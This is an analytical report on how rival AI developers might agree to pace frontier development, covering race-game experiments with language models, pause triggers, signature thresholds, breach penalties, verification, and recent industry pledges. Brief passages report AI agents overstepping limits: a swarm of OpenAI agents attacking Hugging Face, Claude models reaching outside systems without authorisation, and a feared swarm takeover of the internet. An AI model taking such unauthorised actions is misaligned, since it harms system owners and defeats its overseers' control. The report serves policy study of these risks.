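| Share of Unsafe choices | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of companies in either case. There were only ten races for each combination of model, cap and group size, and adding companies also changed the payoffs. The companies in a race share a market worth 4 units a round, regardless of group size, and each pays 1 unit for safety. If all of them play Safe, each earns 0.33 a round in a group of three, earns nothing in a group of four, and loses 0.2 in a group of five. Any increase in unsafe play could therefore come from the smaller market shares as much as from the additional rivals. A fairer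 comparison would increase the market and the prize with group size, so that each company's share stayed the same.

GPT-5-nano's choices varied with its position in the race, while GPT-5.4-nano played much the same in every position. When the prompt did not describe the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time if it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 per cent if it was last. When the prompt described a risk-accepting executive, the pattern reversed, with 63 per cent for leaders and 50 per cent for those in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect that the reversal arises because frequent unsafe play puts a company in front.

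### Races with messages but no joint target

The language models had no joint goal either. The closest was a prompt that described the executives as believing rival firms do better through mutual restraint. It set no target, and the paper gives no separate results for it. The companies could not communicate, and a setback harmed only the company that suffered it.

Other recent games let players talk. In *agi multi agent alignment simulation*, a small 2026 project, language models play the companies that built them. Claude plays Anthropic, for example. The four companies compete for computing power, money and influence over three simulated years and can send one another short messages. A panel of other language models judged that runs with more messages had more cooperation, but cooperative players may simply send more messages. Every player also told the truth about its actions. The companies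 could not sign agreements, although the project lists verifiable contracts as a possible next step.

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), language models played Port of Mars, a game in which five players have to maintain a system they all depend on. Groups survived 81 per cent of the time when they could hold meetings and 71 per cent when they could not. Players often discussed how much to spend on the common system but very rarely the cards that damage it. If companies behaved similarly, talks among them might raise spending on safety research without leading any of them to delay a risky model. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) has language models play rival chief executives, but prompts each to maximise its own firm's results.

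People also act out AI races in *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game described in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Teams play governments and companies for four to five hours. The game can suggest how negotiations might unfold, but it isn't a controlled comparison of different kinds of agreement.

No published race experiment seems to compare a joint safety target with individual ones. According to Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, the project behind the human experiment also plans to test "safety agreements", along with penalties for unsafe behaviour and rewards for safe behaviour.

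### The missing experiment

The simplest test would repeat the human race with the 60 per cent cap, since under the 10 per cent cap the players gain nothing from mutual safety. The software would assign pairs at random, during the same weeks, to one of three versions:

- With a joint target, the two players must keep Unsafe choices to at most a third of all the choices they make between them.
- With individual targets, each player must keep Unsafe choices to at most a third of her own.
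- With no target, they play the original race.

The two targets allow the same total amount of unsafe play. Players in all three versions should see the same running totals for themselves and for the pair. Otherwise, a difference between versions could come from the information players see rather than from the target.

The first version of the experiment should present the target only as an instruction. Later versions could add a bonus for meeting it, equally large for shared and individual targets, to test whether a payment rule works differently from an instruction. Another version could have one player publicly commit to a level of safety, to test the prediction, reported in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that rivals slow down in response to a credible commitment.

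The outcome is hard to guess, because a joint limit creates an allowance that players can compete for. In a nine-round race, the limit allows the pair six Unsafe choices in total. If each player makes three, in the same rounds, they tie, and each has an expected payoff of 49.6 units. If one player makes all six, she wins, and her expected payoff is 70.4 units to her rival's 6.6. Both outcomes meet the joint target, but only the equal one meets the individual targets. A joint limit might therefore encourage each player to use up the allowance before the other does, leaving the slower player to choose between holding back and breaking the limit. The researchers should record how evenly the players divide the Unsafe choices as well as how many they make.

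Some versions would also need a different setback, since a shared limit on risk makes more sense when the players share the danger. Each player could start with 50 units that either player's setback would destroy. Letting the winner's setback wipe out both players' earnings would not be enough, because the loser of a nine-round race has only about 5 to 17 units to lose.

In the existing data, players' individual rates of unsafe play had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. With that much variation, researchers would need up to about 90 pairs per version, or 540 people across three versions, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two versions. If they corrected for making three comparisons, they would need about 120 pairs per version. The 2026 experiment had between 49 and 70.

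Language models could help test the wording cheaply, but they couldn't replace human players. A description of an executive was enough to change the models' choices by 50 points or more, so an instruction to pursue a joint target might change them just as much without showing how people would respond.

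## How could a shared safety commitment among developers be designed?

Anthropic suggested in 2026 that leading AI developers should have the option of pausing together. As Felstead (2026) reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the company said that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Its drafters must also choose what to measure, whether to set one limit for the whole group or one for each company, how many companies must sign before the agreement binds, what the penalty for a breach is and how a member can leave. Nobody has tested these choices on AI developers, so the arguments for and against each option come from theoretical models, written proposals and comparisons with arms control.

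### What to measure

Companies will work towards whatever the agreement measures, which may not be the same as safety.

| What the agreement measures | How a company could comply without becoming safer |
|---|---|
| Spending on safety | Relabel ordinary research as safety research |
| Tests passed | Train models for those particular tests, or find a lenient tester |
| Computing power used in training | Get more from the same computing power with better data and algorithms |
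| Dates of public releases | Keep building and using stronger models internally |
| Safety incidents | Stop looking for incidents, or stop reporting them |
| Estimated risk of catastrophe | Produce low estimates |

Even if every company reports its spending honestly, a spending target may achieve little. In Gan's racing model, making every company devote a quarter of its computing power to safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 54 per cent. A common limit on capability research, set at the level that is best for the companies together, lowers it to 4 per cent and lengthens the transition from 18 months to 69. The scenario is illustrative, but the spending target's weakness is more general, because a company that has to spend more on safety still gains as much as before by arriving first.

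Computing power is easier to observe than spending because it depends on chips and data centres. But *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a cap on the computing power used for training would not halt progress, since better data and algorithms would still improve models. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) concludes that a lasting halt might also have to restrict some research. He lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, and acknowledges that some are not ready and others may be undesirable. Limits on research would be much more intrusive than a cap on computing power because they would govern what people may work on.

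Anyone could check compliance with a rule about release dates, but the rule would miss models that a company uses internally or supplies privately to a single client. A rule that delayed only public releases could also make restraint harder to sustain, because it would lengthen the time between building an AI model and deploying it. In the two-firm model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a longer interval has this effect because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

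Estimated risk is closest to what the public cares about, but it is the hardest of these to measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that a limit on estimated risk gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. A sensible agreement would probably combine a measure that is hard to fake, such as computing power, with tests or risk estimates by outsiders.

### A limit on the total or a floor for each company

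The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed capping the existential risk that each company may create, as judged by third-party assessors. Its example, which Gan (2026) examines in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, is a cap of 1 per cent per company per month. If three companies each stayed at the cap for 18 months and their risks were independent, the chance of a catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42 per cent. With a single cap of 1 per cent a month on all three together, it would be about 17 per cent. A target that looks strict can therefore be much too weak, especially if it applies to each company separately.

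A cap on total risk is harder to operate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved how to measure risk in a way that is comparable between companies and accounts for how it accumulates across them. Even with a perfect measure, the members would need to know who had broken the agreement. Suppose five companies share a yearly limit of 1 per cent and each has been running a risk of 0.2 per cent. If one raises its risk to 0.5 per cent, the total rises to about 1.3 per cent and all five have missed the target. Fining all five would be unfair to the four that did nothing wrong, and fining only the culprit requires an agreed limit for each company.

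So a limit on the total would have to include individual targets to be enforceable. But unlike a uniform floor, these targets would have to change as companies joined or left. If a sixth company joined, each equal share would fall from 0.2 to about 0.17 per cent.

Drafters also have to decide whether to leave the risk or the delay uncertain. A cap on risk leaves the delay uncertain, because companies must slow down for as long as it takes to stay below the cap. In Gan's scenario, the most capable model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety knowledge. Even a company that put all its computing power into safety research would need about 17 months to get below the cap. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as he assumes, the company could not meet the cap within 30 months, the most his scenario allows before a rival might take the lead.

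Rules about how companies use their computing power make the delay predictable instead. In another of the AI Futures Project's examples, a company reserves 70 per cent of its computing power for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, which leaves 5 per cent for capability research. Rivals can work out roughly how much this slows a company down, but nobody knows how much safer it makes the world.

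### What triggers a pause

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing, in which a failed safety test triggers the duty to stop. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, it has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and does not publish related research.
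3. Other developers learn of the failure and also stop work on similar models.
4. The developers investigate the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume work only once they have reached certain safety thresholds.

The third step makes this a shared commitment. When only the developer whose model failed has to stop, it can lose its place in the race by testing honestly. If its rivals must stop too, it falls less far behind when it finds a problem. But everyone stops more often. Suppose each of five developers has a 10 per cent chance of failing a test in any quarter. A developer that stops only for its own failures will stop in one quarter out of ten, but one that stops for anybody's failure will stop in about four out of ten. Companies might respond by pressing for easier tests.

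Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily, under public pressure but without promising anything. They could sign a contract with one another to test, notify and pause. Each could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test all their models and tell every developer when to pause. Or a law could require them to pause. A voluntary pause gives rivals little assurance. The two contractual versions would give them more, but carry a greater risk of breaking antitrust law, which a legal requirement would avoid.

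The version with a common auditor works only if there is a single auditor. *Response to coordinated pausing*, a blog post about the proposal, argues that this is unlikely, because auditing is profitable and companies would look for the most lenient firm. Auditors might then compete by lowering their standards. The agreement could prevent this by naming the auditor, but clients might still sue that auditor over lost profits if it ordered a pause. The post also predicts that companies would quietly drop any contractual penalties once they disagreed about the terms. There is also no accepted measure of how similar two models are, so a developer could claim that a rival's failure had nothing to do with its own work.

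A shared trigger for stopping development should depend on what a model can do, whether or not another model can already do it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that Meta's commitment to stop development applies to models that "uniquely enable" a threat. If every company used this wording and two of them built models that enabled the same threat, neither would have to stop.

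A trigger could also come too late. Gan assumes that progress accelerates, so that capability takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point and three more to cover the rest. Three quarters of the danger falls in those last three months. If this is even roughly right, a committee that took three months to confirm a failed test might decide after the most dangerous period had ended. It would be safer to have companies stop as soon as a model fails and let them appeal afterwards.

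### How many developers must sign

Suppose five developers can each delay their next model. Each delay loses the developer 3 but gains every developer 1, including the one that delays. A developer that delays alone therefore has a net loss of 2. The table shows what happens when more of them delay.

| Number that delay | Gain to each that delays | Gain to each that does not | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
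| 1 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | None left | 10 |

Developers that delay are better off only if at least four of them do so. If the pact takes effect once four have signed, each of the four gains 1 and would lose it by leaving, because the pact would lapse. This makes the pact stable, but the fifth developer gains 4 by staying out and only 2 by joining. Every developer would therefore prefer to be the one outside, and the first to convince the others that it will never sign gets the gain of 4.

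This can stop the pact from forming. Suppose the developers decide at the same time, and each thinks every other developer has a two-thirds chance of signing. Signing and staying out are then equally good on average. If each developer signs with that probability, the pact gets the four signatures it needs only 46 per cent of the time.

If the pact binds only when all five have signed, nobody can free ride by staying out, because a developer that refuses to sign gets 0 instead of 2. But any of them can block the agreement, whether out of self-interest, confusion or dislike of its rivals. If each independently has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, there is a 33 per cent chance that all five will agree and a 74 per cent chance that at least four will. A developer whose delay costs 6 rather than 3 would lose 1 by joining, so it would refuse unless the others paid it. A developer with ordinary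 costs could then pretend to have high ones. Reluctant members can also demand a weaker target in return for signing, as the delegates for Russia and Saudi Arabia did at the mock climate conferences.

A rule requiring four signatures could be combined with a disadvantage for staying out. The fifth developer would rather join if it lost more than 2 by staying out, for instance because members shared valuable test results only with one another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests a similar incentive for states, which could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they took part.

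### Promises that take effect together

A pact with a minimum number of signatures is a form of assurance contract, in which people promise to contribute only if enough others make the same promise. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the crowdfunding site Kickstarter works this way. Like the common commitments described earlier, an assurance contract removes the fear of being the only one to contribute. But people are still tempted to let others reach the required number, which is why the version with four signatures still has a free rider.

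In 1998, the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a variation in which an organiser pays everyone who signed if the contract fails. Suppose a foundation promises 0.5 to each developer that signs a pact requiring all five. Refusing is worth 0 whatever the others do, while signing is worth 2 if the other four sign and 0.5 if any of them refuses. Each developer therefore does better to sign, so all five sign and the foundation pays nothing. But if one has high costs and refuses, the foundation must pay the other four 0.5 each. The bonus also wouldn't bring in the fifth developer when the pact needs only four signatures.

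Individual researchers or AI agents could make the commitment instead of companies. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a project proposal, asks whether researchers would pledge to pause their work under certain conditions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* imagines AI agents that run companies and commit not to build systems above a certain level of capability without adequate safeguards, as long as others do the same.

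All of this assumes that a delay does some good even if one developer carries on. If that developer's model could cause a catastrophe by itself, there might be no benefit unless all five delay. If only four delayed, each would then lose 3 and gain nothing, so only the rule requiring all five would make sense. The required number should therefore depend on which companies could build a dangerous system while the agreement is in force, rather than on how many are willing to join.

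The developer whose signature matters most may also have the best chance of winning the race without an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that even a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning may want to join one. Suppose the race has a 30 per cent chance of ending in disaster, and that losing and disaster are both worth nothing. The leading state then has a 56 per cent chance of winning safely, so it should join unless winning is worth at least 1.8 times as much as cooperating. In that case, the states behind it could offer concessions to persuade it to join.

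### Voluntary pledges in the race game

Companies that have signed a safety commitment can still gain by cheating. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds signing and cheating to the two-player race game described earlier. Before the race, each player can offer to commit to safe play in every round. The commitment holds only if both players agree to it. If one then plays unsafely, the other can punish her by slowing her down, but this also slows the punisher. A player who refuses to commit can take risks without being punished.

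Players in the simulated population follow one of five strategies:

- Punishing pledgers offer to commit. They play safe under an agreement and unsafe without one, and they punish cheats.
- Lenient pledgers do the same but never punish.
- Cheats commit and then play unsafe.
- Open refusers do not commit and play unsafe.
- Independent safe players do not commit but always play safe.

The payoffs from the earlier race show why a pledge can spread. When unsafe play has a 50 per cent chance of ending in disaster, two safe players earn 51 each per round and two unsafe players earn 38.5 each, while a safe player facing an unsafe one earns only 0.6. A punishing pledger avoids the 0.6 when she meets an open refuser. They have no agreement, so she plays unsafe too, and both earn 38.5. Two pledgers each earn 51, minus a small cost for making the agreement. Pledgers therefore earn as much as refusers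 when the two meet, and more when they meet each other, so other players tend to copy them.

When the chance of disaster is only 20 per cent, players earn more if both are unsafe, so refusers do better than pledgers. In the simulations, open refusers dominate when the risk is low. At higher risk there is a range where players would be better off safe but tend to be unsafe, and punishing pledgers dominate in the lower part of it. Independent safe players dominate when the risk is higher still.

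Cheating is a serious problem only if punishing it greatly slows the punisher. In one version of the model, punishment slows the cheat from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher overtakes the cheat. In another, the punisher's speed drops from 1 to 0 while she punishes. Some cheats survive in this second version, but unsafe play in the risky zone is still less common than it is without the pledge.

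Blanket sanctions, by contrast, punish every unsafe player, whether or not she has made a pledge. If they are effective and take few resources to impose, they suppress risk-taking even where the chance of disaster is only 20 per cent, so that players earn 51 instead of 61.6. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. A regulator could avoid it by punishing unsafe play only when the risk is high, but the risk of a new technology may be unclear until people are already using it. Voluntary pledges don't require the regulator to know the risk, because players who would gain from taking risks refuse to sign, while those who would gain from mutual safety sign and accept the penalties. The results are similar if an outside institution punishes signatories who break their pledges, though a weaker penalty is less effective in the risky zone.

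It is less clear that leaving refusers unpunished would be wise for frontier AI. The race game leaves out harm to the public, so a sanction that over-regulates the players may still be what everyone else needs. In a two-player game, a refusal releases only one other player, but in a group of five where everyone must agree, it would release four. Han and colleagues expect their conclusions to carry over to larger groups, but leave commitments among more than two players to future work.

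### What a breach should cost

The players in this model can see each other's unsafe moves, whereas a company might hide a breach. In the five-developer example with everyone signed up, a member that secretly doesn't delay saves 3 and loses the 1 that its own delay would have brought it, so it gains 2. If the others catch it with probability q and impose a penalty F, cheating does not pay when

$$qF > 2$$

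With a 50 per cent chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 4. With a 10 per cent chance, it must exceed 20, which is ten times the gain from cheating.

Penalties large enough to deter frontier developers may be hard to impose. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with such commitments might treat an ordinary fine as a business expense. Members could pay a large deposit to an outside body when they join, so nobody would have to collect the money from an unwilling company later. *Response to coordinated pausing* favors having an industry body suspend companies that break the rules, but this works only if companies value membership highly.

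The other members could also respond to a breach by abandoning the agreement. This takes no organising and removes the cheat's future benefits. But it also punishes members that kept their word and restarts the race the agreement was supposed to stop. A milder rule would let the others speed up only enough to cancel the cheat's advantage.

### How rivals could check on one another

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification between states into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that each side uses its declared AI chips in the way it claims, and they have to make sure that nobody is using a large number of undeclared ones. The researchers describe six methods that could back one another up:

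| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of what they have computed | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the connections between chips | Devices that both sides have vetted compare the data traffic with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare power use with the declared work and repeat parts of it | Technical problems remain unsolved |
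| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations confidentially | A small, loyal team may keep its secret |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People may lie successfully |
| Intelligence agencies | Each state gathers its own evidence | Third parties can't easily confirm the findings |

The methods that rely on people need relatively little preparation. The hardware methods could reveal much more, but Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could evade them until research has made substantial progress. Companies could use most of these methods, but they could not draw on intelligence agencies.

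*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a 2026 guest article in AI Frontiers, argues that a slowdown need not wait for better hardware. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could question staff, examine equipment and read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs, but not change anything. To find hidden projects, governments could check satellite images and electricity use, and compare the chips each side has declared with the sales records of the few companies that make advanced chips.

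One objection is that the inspectors would learn trade secrets. One reply is that these secrets already leak when employees change jobs or publish research, and that states can steal much of the rest. This reply works better for governments than for companies, because a leading developer might lose its lead by cooperating with inspectors. It would therefore want the inspectors to be independent of its rivals and to report only whether it had complied.

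*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) describes deals between pairs of companies, which would verify each other's compliance without a third party. It argues that violations are easier to observe when there are few companies. However, two companies that check only each other might both prefer to overlook breaches that mainly endanger other people.

Inspectors also need to find a breach early enough for the others to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. If the trailing country secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it would take 12 months to catch up. But computing power continues to grow during the pause, so two years into the pause it would need less than six months. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring when there is less time to respond.

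In Gan's example, after about 19 months the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this period to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the beginning. If both countries do verified safety research during the pause, the period is 25 to 26 months, because cooperation is then worth more. If the laggard has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These numbers depend on assumed payoffs, but they suggest that an agreement among closely matched companies would need especially fast and thorough checks.

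### How a member leaves and how a pause ends

Few companies would sign an agreement they could never leave, and a permanent halt would also give up the benefits of better AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that most proposals therefore include an end point. One option is a fixed date, as in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, where the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. A date is clear, but it may arrive before the systems are safe. Members also have little to lose by cheating in the last weeks, because the agreement is about to end. Another option is to resume when models meet a safety standard. This gives companies a reason to do the necessary research, but also a reason to argue that the standard requires less than it does.

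Members may also want to leave early, so the agreement should require notice to give the others time to respond. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that could enforce a notice period. The owner of a set of AI chips could irreversibly lock them into certain rules for a fixed period and prove to others that she had done so. Two rivals could each do this on condition that the other did too. Suppose they had to renew a two-year commitment six months before it ran out. If one did not renew, the other would have six months to prepare for its departure. But the devices would restrain only the chips they were attached to, so inspectors would still have to look for hidden chips.

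An agreement should also set how fast companies may go when the pause ends. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples every year, which doubles the speed of research. By his equations, if companies paused for a year at the start of the 18-month transition and then resumed capability research with half of their computing power, they would finish the transition about 11 months after resuming. The pause would delay the end of the transition by only about five months, and the most dangerous stretch would pass faster than without a pause. To preserve the full year's delay, companies would have to resume with an eighth of their computing power.

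## Have AI developers so far adopted shared targets or individual ones?

Almost all the promises AI developers have made set individual targets. No group of developers has publicly agreed on a limit for their combined risk or a common pace, although several of their leaders said in 2026 that the industry should slow down. The table sorts the main promises by what they require.

| Promise | Who makes it | What it requires | Does it depend on rivals? | Who checks |
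|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | OpenAI | Stop competing with a rival and help it | Yes, a careful rival must be close to success | OpenAI |
| White House commitments (2023) | Each signatory | Testing, security and disclosure, with no risk limit | No | No designated body |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Each signatory | Keep risk below thresholds it sets itself | No | Mainly the company |
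| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 (February 2026) | Anthropic | Pause if safeguards are inadequate | Yes, Anthropic must have a significant lead | Mainly Anthropic |
| Embedded evaluators (September 2026) | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | Give outsiders employee-like access | No | The evaluators |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Each of six companies | Four layers of controls and audits, with no risk limit | No | An outside auditor and a board committee |

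### Two promises that depend on rivals

Under an unusual clause in OpenAI's 2018 charter, the company would stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI expected to work out the details case by case, but it suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

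If every developer made this promise and they all agreed on when it applied, the race would end once one of them got close, because the others would join the leader instead of cutting corners to catch up. But the charter binds only OpenAI, which also decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to deserve its help. A company that thinks poorly of its rivals' safety work would never have to stop competing.

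Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* makes the opposite exception. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0, from February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. One argument for the change is that a pause may not make anyone safer if it only lets a less careful company overtake.

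However, the clause would do little even if all developers adopted it. Suppose each counted three months as a significant lead. Only one company can be three months ahead of all the others, so the clause would never bind more than one at a time. If the two leading companies were two months apart, it would bind nobody. In the race models, companies that know their positions cut safety most when the race is close, which is when the clause would not apply.

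In the same policy, Anthropic promises to follow its own industry-wide recommendations if other developers do. This is closer to a shared commitment, but two companies with identical promises of this kind could wait for each other forever, because each keeps its promise by doing nothing as long as the other does nothing. An assurance contract avoids this problem by making everyone's duties start at the same time.

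### Signing together, acting separately

Companies have also signed several documents as a group. Seven agreed to voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, and eight more followed in September. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), how companies should handle risk depends on each system's capabilities. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Each company's commitments applied whether or not the others kept theirs.

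The July signatories also promised to set up or join a forum for developing shared standards. Less than a week later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. IAPP's *After White House announcement, top tech companies form AI partnership* reports that the forum's work was to include technical evaluations, benchmarks and industry standards. An industry forum like this can't order a member to delay a model that fails a test the forum recommends.

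The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, came closer to setting a limit. Each company promised to define thresholds at which the risks from its models would be intolerable unless reduced, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. These are individual targets in the strictest sense, because each company sets its own thresholds and is judged by its own results.

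The Seoul list was unusually international, including Zhipu AI from China, Mistral AI from France, and companies from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Individual pledges may have made that possible, as they did for the Paris climate agreement. But they also meant that one company could set a far looser threshold than another, and nobody had to add up the risks across companies.

### Employees ask for brakes

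AI company employees signed the July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier" as individuals, so it was not a promise by any company. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to use those tools yet.

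The signatories included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior staff from Google DeepMind and Meta. Their published comments show that they had agreed on little. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

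These differences matter because a shared target must specify a level, which the statement did not. People who would slow AI development only in an emergency can sign it alongside people who would slow it immediately.

### A plan with one unilateral step

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that the industry must improve AI capabilities more slowly because AI had begun to speed up its own development and safety work was not keeping up. He also cited the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. He feared that a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time for safety research.

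His plan has three steps, and only the first is an individual promise:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

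Anthropic committed to the first step, placing evaluators inside the company, without waiting for other developers. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and called the step the key to verifying any later promise about pace. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "great idea" and said his company would do the same.

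If the companies took the second step, they would have a shared target, or at least a common limit. Amodei's peers supported him in general terms. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI (also called SpaceXAI), wrote "Dario is right", but neither his reply nor Altman's endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This policy differs from Amodei's because it would leave companies free to build stronger models and use them internally, including to build still stronger ones.

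Altman's quick reply suggests that an individual pledge can spread without a common commitment. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This is plausible for evaluators, who cost a company far less than a delay does. It is less plausible for pace, because a company that slows down may attract some cautious researchers but also risks losing customers, investors and researchers who want to work on the best models.

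Some cooperation had apparently begun before the essay. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026). He compared this work to the long cooperation on safety among airlines and aircraft makers. This is one company's account, and it doesn't describe a joint target or a new standards body.

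### What six companies signed at the White House

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Some commentators use the document's other title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". One is Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* gives both titles.

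"Joint" describes how the companies signed it better than it describes what they owe. The text, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length, begins from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company is then to have four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor its models during training and deployment, including for dangers involving cyberattacks and for biological and chemical threats.
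- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the other three.

These are individual targets for procedures, not results. All the signatories could comply with the Accord and pass their audits while their combined risk grew. The Accord also doesn't name the auditors or specify what they must test. If each company picks its own auditor, auditors may compete by being lenient, as one critic feared with coordinated pausing.

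One part of the Accord does involve joint action. The companies agreed to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). These meetings could eventually produce a common minimum standard. But companies promised something similar in 2023, and the Accord doesn't commit them to adopt the standards they draft.

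It also has little force. Trump called it "morally binding", but National Law Review notes that it is voluntary, carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The signatories said they would carry out the measures whether or not a law required them, and that writing them into law over time might make sense. The Federal Trade Commission may still act against a US company that breaks a public promise, because it can treat a false promise as deception, but the penalty would be far too small to outweigh the benefit of winning the race.

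The list of signatories also has gaps. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Their absence doesn't release the signatories, because no signatory's duties depend on what other companies do. This makes the Accord less likely to collapse when a company stays out, but it also means that a company that does more gets nothing from its rivals in return. The uniform common commitment worked in the Munich experiment because it provided that return.

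Still, the Accord was more than many people would have predicted in mid-September, when Trump was dismissing the danger of an AI takeover as "a HOAX". It also addressed a real failing. Infosecurity Magazine connects the Accord's language about models that hack other systems with recent disclosures by three signatories. Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached outside systems without authorisation.

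### The pledges after two months

By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In his second essay, Amodei outlined a possible US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pacing frontier AI development more generally. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

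A law of this kind would most likely set the same individual target for every company. But unlike separate pledges, it would bind all of them at once, including those that never signed one, so it would remove much of the fear of being the only company to slow down.

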